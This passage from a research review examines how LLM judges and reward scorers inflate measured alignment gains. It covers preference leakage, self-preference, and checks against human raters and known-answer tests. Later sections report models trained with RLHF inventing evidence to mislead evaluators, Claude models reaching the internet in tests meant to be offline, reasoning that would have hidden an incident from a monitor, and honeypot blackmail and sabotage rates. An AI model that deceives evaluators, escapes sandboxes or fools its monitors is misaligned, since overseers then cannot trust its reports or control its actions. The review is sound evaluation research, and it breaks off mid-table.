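In the experiments so far, the students were trained on the judge's own text. In AI feedback, the judge may only choose between answers, so the most relevant comparison for alignment is between these two kinds of training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written answers, sampled two of its answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and had GPT-4o and Gemini each pick the better one. They then trained one student on each teacher's picks with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, a ratio of 1.11, compared with 23.6% for fine-tuning on the teachers' answers. When they put four of a teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, without any training, the score was −2.7%.

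An answer of several hundred words shows its writer's style in every sentence, whereas a preference label only records a choice between two texts that the judge may not have written. Li and colleagues also cite research in which models memorised less of their data when trained on pairs than with ordinary fine-tuning.

How they calculate the leakage score probably matters as well. If both teachers pick the same answer, both students receive the same training example, so only the pairs on which the teachers disagree can make the students differ. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one another on more than 80% of comparisons. If GPT-4o and Gemini agree about as often, more than four-fifths of the two DPO training sets were identical. Both students could have learned to write longer answers, and both judges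 could have overrated them for it, without raising the leakage score, because the 5.2% covers only biases that differ between the judges.

One round of DPO is also mild optimisation. The judge never scores the answers that the policy learns to write, so the policy can't learn by trial and error which of them the judge overrates. The policies that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained did learn this, over many steps of reinforcement learning. The DPO result is therefore weak evidence about a long run of reinforcement learning against an LLM judge.

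Sharma and colleagues compared the same two kinds of training in early 2024, but they wanted to know which produces the better model. They fine-tuned several open models on ShareGPT prompts and applied DPO with preferences from GPT-4 or Claude. The model that supplied the preferences also graded the results on AlpacaEval, using the same prompt template for preference labeling and grading.

When GPT-3.5 wrote the fine-tuning answers, AI feedback usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers without AI feedback did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the fine-tuning answers and the preferences, the feedback added little or nothing. The results with Claude were similar. Sharma and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from pairing a weak teacher with a strong critic.

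They found it surprising that imitation could match training on the evaluator's own preferences, and illustrated one explanation with a simulation of 100 possible answers of known quality. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between pairs of its own answers improved the student, but those answers rarely included a very good one to reinforce, so copying the teacher worked better.

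Preference leakage suggests a further explanation. If copying the judge's text inflates a win rate more than learning from its labels does, the comparison favoured fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues used one model as the scorer in both training and evaluation, partly to reduce concerns about overoptimisation, but this would have hidden any overoptimisation. Better answers and leakage probably both contributed, and an unrelated evaluator could have shown how much each did.

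### Judges trained on another judge's verdicts

Many developers replace an expensive judge with a small open model trained on its verdicts. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that the small model inherits a preference for the original judge's answers. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on comparisons with verdicts and written explanations from GPT-4, and repeated the training with ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

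Both judges then compared pairs of MT-Bench answers in which one answer came from GPT-4. Human raters preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time, the judge taught by GPT-3.5 Turbo 66.5%, and the judge taught by GPT-4 75.3%. The human figure appears to count ties against GPT-4, so the gap of about 9 percentage points between the two trained judges is a fairer measure of the effect of learning from GPT-4.

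A harder test used pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer, under instructions to make it off-topic, incomplete or wrong. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Mistral-7B scored 32.2% before any training as a judge, 26.9% after learning from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.2% after learning from GPT-4. It already tended to choose GPT-4's polished bad answers, and learning from GPT-4 made this worse. But on ordinary benchmarks, the judge taught by GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than the one taught by GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have chosen the more biased judge.

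Liu, Li and colleagues also repeated the training using only the comparisons on which the two teachers gave the same verdict. Accuracy on GPT-4's deliberately bad answers was still lower with GPT-4 as teacher, at 18.0% compared with 23.0% for the other teacher. Since the verdicts were identical, the difference must come from the explanations. This supports the suspicion that the reasoning judges trained by Liu, Yu and colleagues picked up errors from the gold-standard judge along with its written reasoning.

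As a remedy, they had a second, less biased model help to filter out doubtful verdicts, list serious flaws in each answer and rewrite the explanations to match. Accuracy on the bad answers rose to 39.1%, and the judge's preference for GPT-4 on MT-Bench fell to 68.7%. The judge still chose the worse answer in about six out of ten of those cases, so it remains a poor check on a model trained with GPT-4's help.

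### What the judges respond to

To find out what the related judges were responding to, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the students' answers, each time removing one kind of feature while keeping the meaning.

| Answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

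Removing style or format cut the leakage score almost in half for the first pair and by less than a quarter for the second. The remaining leakage is not necessarily due to content, because Li and colleagues removed style and format separately and the rewriting may have left traces of both.

Judges do not seem to need to recognize their own students' answers to favor them. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify these answers, two scored between 41% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Llama 3.3 was right in only 29.8% of direct comparisons. That is too low for guessing, so it may have detected a real difference and misinterpreted it, unless many of its replies were invalid. A small text classifier distinguished the three students' answers with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers did contain clear traces of their teachers.

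In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by contrast, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned models to recognise their own text and found that self-preference rose in proportion to recognition. Recognition may strengthen a judge's preference for its own writing, but leakage evidently occurs without it, so telling the judge to be fair is unlikely to help. In a separate test on human-labelled pairs involving GPT-4's students, Li and colleagues found that the judge erred in favour of the related model more often than against it, by 17.8 points without a warning against self-preference and 18.3 points with one.

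### Whether the related answer is simply better

The leakage score largely controls for the possibility that a judge favours a related model's answer because it is better. Both judges grade the same two students, so a real difference in quality would influence both. Studies of self-preference usually lack this control.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng counted a preference as self-preference only if human annotators judged the texts equally good. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers instead. Eleven open models answered problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, then compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The analysis covered the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

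When the strongest judges preferred their own answers, they were usually right. Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of these cases in mathematics, and the largest models were right in 81% to 89% of them in the other two subjects. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was the wrong one in the pair, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in factual knowledge.

The high figures are less reassuring than they look because they mostly reflect how good the model is at mathematics. If a model has the correct answer in 96 of 100 such pairs, a judge that always chose itself, without reading anything, would be right 96% of the time. The 86% is more informative about the judge, but it need not reflect bias toward its own answers. A model that got a problem wrong may not know how to solve it, and would then find any plausible wrong answer convincing, whoever wrote it.

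Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations with a control. For each question on which the judge's own answer was inferior, they found another model that also gave an inferior answer. They measured how strongly the judge favoured each of the two over the same better answer, and counted only the excess for the judge's own answer as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, which included reproductions of four earlier studies, this excess averaged 10.4% of the self-preference the earlier method would have reported. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

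The average hides large differences. The table shows a selection of judges.

| Judge and task | Preference for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
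| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, factual knowledge | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

For the two largest models in the table, about a third of the preference remains after the control, though the mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 questions. Developers are more likely to use large models like these as judges than the small ones that lower the average. The summaries come from the same datasets that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng used, and among these summaries GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries more than its own.

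Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, shows how random guessing can look like self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority verdict of three unrelated models as a stand-in for true quality, and counted any win rate that a judge gave itself above that as bias. *Play Favorites* uses regression for a similar purpose. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points. But a judge that chooses at random gives itself a 50% win rate, and would show the same bias if the panel gave its answers a win rate of 8.3%. In the control by Roytburg and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose inferior answers about half the time whether or not it had written them.

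Larger models overrated themselves much less in this study. The excess was 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Llama gave it 50.0% and the panel gave it 54.5%, so the panel's ratings fully justified its apparent self-preference. These results are consistent with the large excesses in the table because Chen, Wang and colleagues average over all questions here, and a strong model's answer is clearly inferior on only some of them. The panel is an imperfect substitute for human annotators. It agreed with them on 74% of the comparisons the study checked, so differences of two or three points are hard to interpret.

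A judge can show little self-preference without being independent of the model it is compared with. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B overrated itself against Qwen2.5-7B by 10.5 points before instruction tuning, but by only 2.1 points after both models were fine-tuned on UltraChat. The bias presumably shrank because their answers had become more alike. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the UltraChat dialogues, so the two models now also shared a teacher and were probably worse as independent checks on each other.

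For estimating common method bias, the control by Roytburg and colleagues also removes too much, because it excludes every error that a judge would make equally about another model's answer. A policy in training can exploit those errors too, for example by writing a kind of wrong proof that the judge accepts from any model. The control may also subtract favouritism towards related models, if some of the comparison answers came from the judge's own family. The 10.4% is therefore an estimate of how much of a judge's preference for its own inferior answers depends on having written them, and the share of a reported alignment gain that is false could be much larger.

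It is also unclear whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before the verdict, and least often when they reasoned at length. With the control, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference for some models but increased it for the Qwen models. Both results could be true if reasoning mainly makes judges more accurate, and so less likely to accept wrong answers from any source.

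### Whether good writers are good judges

If the models that write the best answers are also the best judges, developers have a reason to use the strongest model for both jobs. In the experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, models that solved more problems were also more accurate at picking the correct answer from a pair. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming. Both abilities were scored against known answers, so a judge's preferences could not have produced these correlations.

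Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found an even closer relationship on open-ended questions. They ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred the models' answers to a baseline, and again by how often the models' verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 on Arena-Hard and 0.84 on AlpacaEval. These figures exclude the more than half of pairs on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With those pairs included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74.

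Both measurements behind the 0.97 depend on GPT-4o. A model whose preferences resemble GPT-4o's will write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and give verdicts that match GPT-4o's, so some of the 0.97 may reflect similarity to GPT-4o rather than general ability. Liu, Liu and Cohan provide a partial check by comparing models' skill as judges with their ranking by human voters on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Across 23 models, the correlation was 0.86 when GPT-4o supplied the verdicts treated as correct and 0.89 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The relationship between answering well and judging well is therefore real, but somewhat weaker than 0.97 suggests.

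The ranking of individual models depended much more on which model was the judge. When GPT-4o judged, an earlier version of GPT-4o came second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tenth. When Claude judged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and the earlier GPT-4o tied for seventh. If the strongest available model also wrote or labelled the training data, a strong model from another family is therefore a better choice of evaluator.

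## Checks against human raters and tests with known answers

A judge from another model family is still a language model, and it may overrate the same answers as the training scorer. Human raters and tests with known answers are different kinds of instrument, so they should share less of the training scorer's method variance. However, a confident wrong answer can fool a human rater, and a maths test can miss a real improvement in conversation.

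### Early experiments with human graders

The clearest early failure comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a project that aimed to replace human raters in research with cheap simulated ones. The researchers prompted OpenAI models in 13 ways to act as annotators, then flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. They fitted a reward model to these labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with reinforcement learning. The same simulated annotators, without the flips, then compared the trained model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

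Training raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% as judged by simulated annotators, but lowered it from 44% to 43% as judged by crowdworkers, a retained share of about −0.1. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the true gain in human ratings could have been as high as 4 points, a retained share of roughly 0.4.

Training on AI labels could also produce a gain that human raters confirmed. A policy trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, without added noise, won 50% of the crowdworkers' comparisons. A policy trained on human labels won 55%, and GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did.

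Using the same GPT-4 prompt for both training and evaluation gave a misleading picture of how long to train. When people did both jobs, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation continued, but it did not fall when GPT-4 did both. Dubois and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's labels are more consistent, which makes the reward model harder to exploit. GPT-4 may also have failed to detect a decline that its own preferences had caused. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

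AlpacaFarm's best-known result is a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human rankings of training methods. The methods were trained and graded in simulation, then retrained on human labels and graded by people. The correlation is evidence that the simulator can be used to pick a good training method, but a model trained in the simulator may still be no better than it was before that training.

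The crowdworkers were not fully independent of the AI judges either. The researchers dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. The remaining workers preferred the longer answer in 62% of pairs, close to the simulated annotators' 64%. Reinforcement learning had more than doubled the length of the answers.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had better results with AI feedback. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 and asked people to compare the trained policies with the fine-tuned models from which training had started. For harmlessness, people rated each answer separately and judged 64% of the starting model's answers harmless.

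| Source of the training signal | Wins on summaries | Wins in helpful dialogue | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from a large PaLM 2 | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Labels from a small PaLM 2 | 68% | – | – |
| Direct scores from a small PaLM 2 | 74% | 66% | – |

These are all human ratings, so they don't give a retained share, but they allow a comparison between AI and human feedback. On the log-odds scale, the large model's labels produced 90% of the gain that human labels produced on summaries, and 93% in helpful dialogue. Any bias in the human graders should have favoured the policy trained on human labels.

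For helpful dialogue (the last row), the same checkpoint served as both the starting policy and the scorer, and people still preferred the trained version in 66% of comparisons. A model's scores for its own answers can therefore be enough to improve it.

The trained policies wrote longer answers, but people still preferred their answers after Lee and colleagues controlled for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

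Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, took self-scoring further. Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair for DPO. They then repeated the process with the resulting model. The table compares the model before any self-scoring with the model after two rounds.

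| Measure | Before | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 | 6.78 | 7.25 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 35.5 | 31.9 |

The win rate doubled and answers became 2.3 times as long, while scores on the five tests with known answers fell by an average of 2.4 points. Yuan and colleagues point out that the training prompts had little to do with the skills these tests measure. The scores therefore show that the improvement did not extend to knowledge and reasoning, but they don't show that the conversational gain was false. In a small blind check, human raters also preferred the later models by a growing margin.

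### What tests with known answers add

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style over Substance*, examined whether models that LLM judges rate highly also do better on objective tests. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items with known answers. Its three parts test world knowledge, instruction following and safety, which represent the common alignment goals of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness respectively. World knowledge represents honesty on the reasoning that a model can't deliberately tell the truth without knowing it.

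One study measured how DPO changed the scores of three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The training preferences came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated, and a later version of GPT-4 judged the answers on Arena-Hard. The training scorer and the evaluator were therefore closely related models. The table gives the change in points after DPO.

| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
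|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The margin of error is 0.5 points for each knowledge score, 0.3 for each safety score and about 3.5 for each instruction-following score. The knowledge losses in all three models and the safety gain for the Magpie model are therefore fairly clear, but the instruction-following margins are too wide to show whether DPO helped. The Arena-Hard column alone would not have shown the knowledge losses. Points of win rate and points of accuracy are not comparable, so dividing one column by another would not give a retained share.

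The gap is not entirely due to the judge being an AI. Feuer and colleagues also compared scores for eight leading models on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM, the two with known answers, correlated with each other at 0.94. Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, correlated with them at 0.51 and 0.40, and Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, at 0.65 and 0.68. Human preferences therefore also diverged from the objective tests, though apparently less than the judge's did. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9, so these data cannot support the paper's broader claim that LLM judgments do not correlate with objective measures.

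To find out what the judge rewarded, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria. After DPO, the Magpie model scored 67.8 overall, 73.9 for completeness and 72.8 for style, but only 54.4 for correctness, 51.0 for safety and 17.0 for conciseness. Across the models, the overall score closely followed the scores for completeness and style. Because the same judge gave all these ratings, an answer that made a good overall impression may have received higher marks on several criteria.

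The researchers then altered this model's answers and measured how much of its score it lost.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Strongly compressed | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalised sarcasm seven times as much as a factual error, which seems disproportionate. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the sarcastic rewrite affected the whole answer and the factual edit changed only one claim. The judge may also have failed to detect the error, in which case the smaller penalty would reflect a lack of knowledge rather than the weight it gives to accuracy.

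Later work has found a similar pattern with stronger judges, including the loss of accuracy in the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tests more directly whether a judge can teach a model to answer correctly. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on short factual questions, with Claude Sonnet judging the answers. The models could also say they did not know.

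A model can raise its score on such questions just by declining to answer the ones it would get wrong. The researchers therefore compared each trained model with its untrained version, which they made abstain equally often. They decided when the untrained version should abstain by sampling 32 of its answers to each question and measuring how much those answers agreed. Over 18 training runs, the trained models scored an average of only 0.3 points higher when graded against the correct answers.

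The judge may not have caused such a small gain. Averaged over four of the six combinations of model and dataset, the advantage was 0.7 points with the ordinary judge and still only 1.0 point when the judge could see the correct answer. The main obstacle was apparently that these models learned few new facts from being graded, however good the grader was. A small gain on a known-answer test is therefore weak evidence of a biased judge unless a better scorer would have produced a larger one.

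### How much a small human check can show

Human graders in recent studies have mostly confirmed that training helped, but few of the studies can show by how much. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the experts preferred the trained model's research plans. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar result for a policy trained on a dataset of human preferences. GPT-5-nano chose the policy's answers over reference answers in 68.5% of 200 comparisons, while two of the researchers chose them in 70.0% and 71.5%.

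Each researcher disagreed with GPT-5-nano on about a quarter of the pairs, but the win rates were similar because the disagreements went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The sample also mixed answers from all stages of training, so the comparison could have missed a judge that was accurate early in training and too generous later.

Some studies have no such check. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) acknowledges that it had not yet measured its judge's agreement with people or other judges. Its main check was to apply the same judge to new questions, which can detect memorised training prompts but not a preference that the judge applies everywhere.

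*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces PDO, a method that searches for a good prompt by having Llama 3.3 compare the answers that different prompts produce. The paper went further than most by giving Llama 3.3 reference answers when it graded the final prompts for answering web search questions. PDO's prompts beat those from an earlier method, SPO, by 0.18 on a five-point scale.

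The researchers recognised that this was circular and had four other models regrade saved answers to one type of question. PDO's lead over SPO was 0.12 with Mistral Large, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On average, 83% of the original lead remained. But Llama 3.3 had also selected SPO's prompts, so any inflation that both methods shared would have cancelled out. The share that remains of the improvement over an unoptimised prompt could therefore be different.

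For the human check, ten graduate students compared PDO's and SPO's answers on 20 examples without knowing which was which. On average, 87% of them preferred the answer that Llama 3.3 had scored higher. The 200 judgments aren't independent, because people who read the same two answers tend to agree. If we treat the 20 examples as the sample, the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 100%. The check rules out the possibility that the judge was guessing, at least on examples like these. It can't reveal differences that the judge missed, because the researchers selected only examples on which the two answers had received different scores.

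It also can't rule out a large bias in favour of PDO. If a judge gives one system a win rate of $w$ and people disagree with it on a fraction $\delta$ of the pairs, the human win rate $h$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$w-\delta \;\le\; h \;\le\; w+\delta$$

Suppose the judge preferred PDO in 65% of the examples. With 13% disagreement, people might prefer PDO in 52% to 78% of them. Its lead over an even split would then be between 2 and 28 points, compared with the judge's 15, so the retained share could be between 13% and 187%. An agreement rate doesn't show which system the disagreements favour, so a study should report the human win rate alongside the judge's.

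Even then, small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. The table gives the 95% margin of error for a human win rate near 50%, with one verdict per pair.

| Number of pairs | Margin of error | Study with a check of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | Wu and colleagues |
| 50 | ±14 points | Yuan and colleagues |
| 200 | ±7 points | *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* |
| 805 | ±3.5 points | Dubois and colleagues |

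If a judge overstates a win rate by 5 points and people disagree with it on a quarter of the pairs, a study would need about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the overstatement. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers only $242 in 2023 to compare one model's answers on all 805 of their test prompts, although experts in medicine or programming would cost far more.

The choice of raters also matters. In the self-rewarding experiment, three of the researchers judged each pair of answers. They did not know which model had written which answer, but they could probably often guess, because the later models' answers were much longer.

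### People as an instrument

Human approval can also rise without a matching improvement in quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks on which they could check people's verdicts. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a second model, trained either on general chat preferences or on human judgments of similar arguments. In the other, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for each one that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

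Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program. They received a bonus for correct judgments. The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong answers that they accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
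| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so almost none of the gain in approval reflected better answers. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead in a control experiment, correctness rose and the models misled people much less often.

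In the programming task, the training scorer and the human evaluators shared a method almost by design. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts. Human raters are therefore not necessarily independent of an automated scorer. If the scorer uses the same shortcuts as the raters, a policy that learns to exploit the scorer may fool the raters too.

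A later replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far the reading results apply to ordinary training. They examined the code and found serious problems. The training program cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not see the passage at all. The policy could therefore still learn to sound convincing when it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

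A repeat of the general-preferences version used full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Another test kept the newer model and the reasoning but went back to shortened passages and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, although the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. The large gain in accuracy therefore depended on giving both models the full text.

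The original researchers replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. The 2024 results are therefore good evidence that training against a poorly informed scorer can mislead people, but weak evidence about how often this happens when the scorer can check the answer.

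The timing of a rating can matter too. In *RLHS* (2025), 200 participants used AI models in a simulated marketplace. One model had learned from immediate feedback and another from feedback that took simulated consequences into account. Participants were slightly more satisfied with the first model at the time, but their satisfaction with it dropped sharply in hindsight. The second model served users' interests better, so a human check that collected only immediate ratings would have favoured the wrong model.

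People may not have stable opinions on questions of value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often come up with an answer on the spot when asked to rate something they have no real view on. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A retained share based on such ratings could change considerably with the choice of raters.

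### Whether validating the judge is enough

Many developers who build products on language models are less concerned about using one model in both roles. According to *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (2025), part of the AI Evals FAQ on machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain's website, this is usually fine because judging is a different task from the one the product performs. The important test is whether the judge's verdicts match human labels on data set aside for that comparison. The FAQ recommends asking narrow yes-or-no questions and measuring separately how often the judge accepts good outputs and how often it rejects bad ones. If agreement is poor, it recommends trying another model.

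This advice is sensible when nobody is optimising the product against the judge. A narrow question makes a general impression less likely to influence the verdict, and measuring the two error rates separately reveals leniency that an overall agreement rate can hide. A judge from another model family that nobody has checked against human labels may well be worse than a validated one from the same family.

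Human labels cover only the outputs that existed when people labelled them, so a judge's measured error rates may not hold after further training. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and rejects 90% of bad ones, and half of a model's answers are good. The judge passes 52.5% of them. Training then raises the share of good answers to 55%, but also makes the bad ones more convincing, so the judge rejects only 70% of them. It now passes 65.8%. The apparent gain is 13.3 points and the true gain is 5, so only 38% of the apparent gain is real. Correcting the new pass rate with the old error rates would not help, because it would still put the share of good answers at 66% instead of 55%.

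A fall of 20 points in the rejection rate is plausible, since the rate at which people rejected wrong answers fell by 18 to 24 points in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. LLM judges can fail in a similar way. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against judges that had agreed closely with the gold-standard judge before training, but the policies' gold-standard scores still fell. Machine translation researchers call the same problem metric interference. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found that using a quality metric to filter training data or choose between translations distorts that metric's later scores for individual translations. It also affected related metrics that nobody had optimised for directly.

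High agreement can also come from features other than the quality being judged. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes judges that ignore the quality they are supposed to assess and still reproduce 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets, because features such as length often correlate with the preferred answer. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The datasets differ, so this comparison doesn't show that the annotators ignored quality, but matching human agreement was evidently not enough to make them safe to train against.

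Choosing among prompts by their pass rate creates the same problem as choosing among checkpoints. But this selection is much weaker than reinforcement learning, so the original labels will probably stay useful for longer.

The remedy fits easily into Husain's procedure. After each round of optimisation, a developer can have people label a fresh sample of outputs from the old and new versions, without telling them which is which, and measure the judge's error rates separately for each version. If the judge accepts a larger share of the bad outputs from the new version than from the old one, part of the reported gain is false, even if the judge did well on the original labels.

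## Evidence from developers' reports and outside testers

Calculating a retained share requires the training scorer, which only the developer can access for most deployed models. Developers publish system cards, reports that describe how they tested a new model, but these rarely identify the reward models and judges used in training. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from cases where another test, another company or ordinary use contradicted a developer's own measurements.

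### Who grades the alignment tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Its training section mentions public and private data, text generated by other models, and post-training towards the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, but does not name a training scorer. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, with some help from outside testers. Its crowdworkers choose preferred answers for training and also help with safety evaluation, so the human raters for training and evaluation may also overlap.

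Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, in which one language model, the investigator, puts the tested model in situations that might bring out bad behaviour, and a judge scores the transcripts. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic previously used a version of its previous best model with reduced guardrails for this work, so that no model graded itself. For Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, it used both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. The trends in scores were consistent between the two, and Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. This comparison could not have revealed a bias that both Claude models share, so a judge from another developer would have been a stronger check.

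Claude models have been documented grading Claude models. It is plausible to infer that the judges' preferences also shaped the training, because Anthropic's research describes Claude writing and revising training answers, but the amount of overlap in any released model is unknown. Anthropic evidently takes the general problem seriously, since its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", and the later system card has sections on the audit's blind spots and on self-recognition bias.

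Anthropic also uses Claude to look for incidents. After Claude models reached the open internet in four cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. It found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is only modest reassurance, because a reviewer that catches half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time, and known incidents may be easier to spot than the rest.

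Some evidence also suggests that a model's explanations can mislead an automated reviewer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, cite Anthropic's conclusion that its offline monitor would probably have missed one of the incidents because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A reviewer related to the model may be especially likely to accept the same faulty reasoning, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

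### Training for one test

Anthropic has reported a gain that appeared on one test and not on another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas called honeypots. In these tests, a model with a strong goal gets a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases, averaged across the three kinds of test.

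The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant behaved well. For another dataset, they changed the scenarios so that the user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypot tests |
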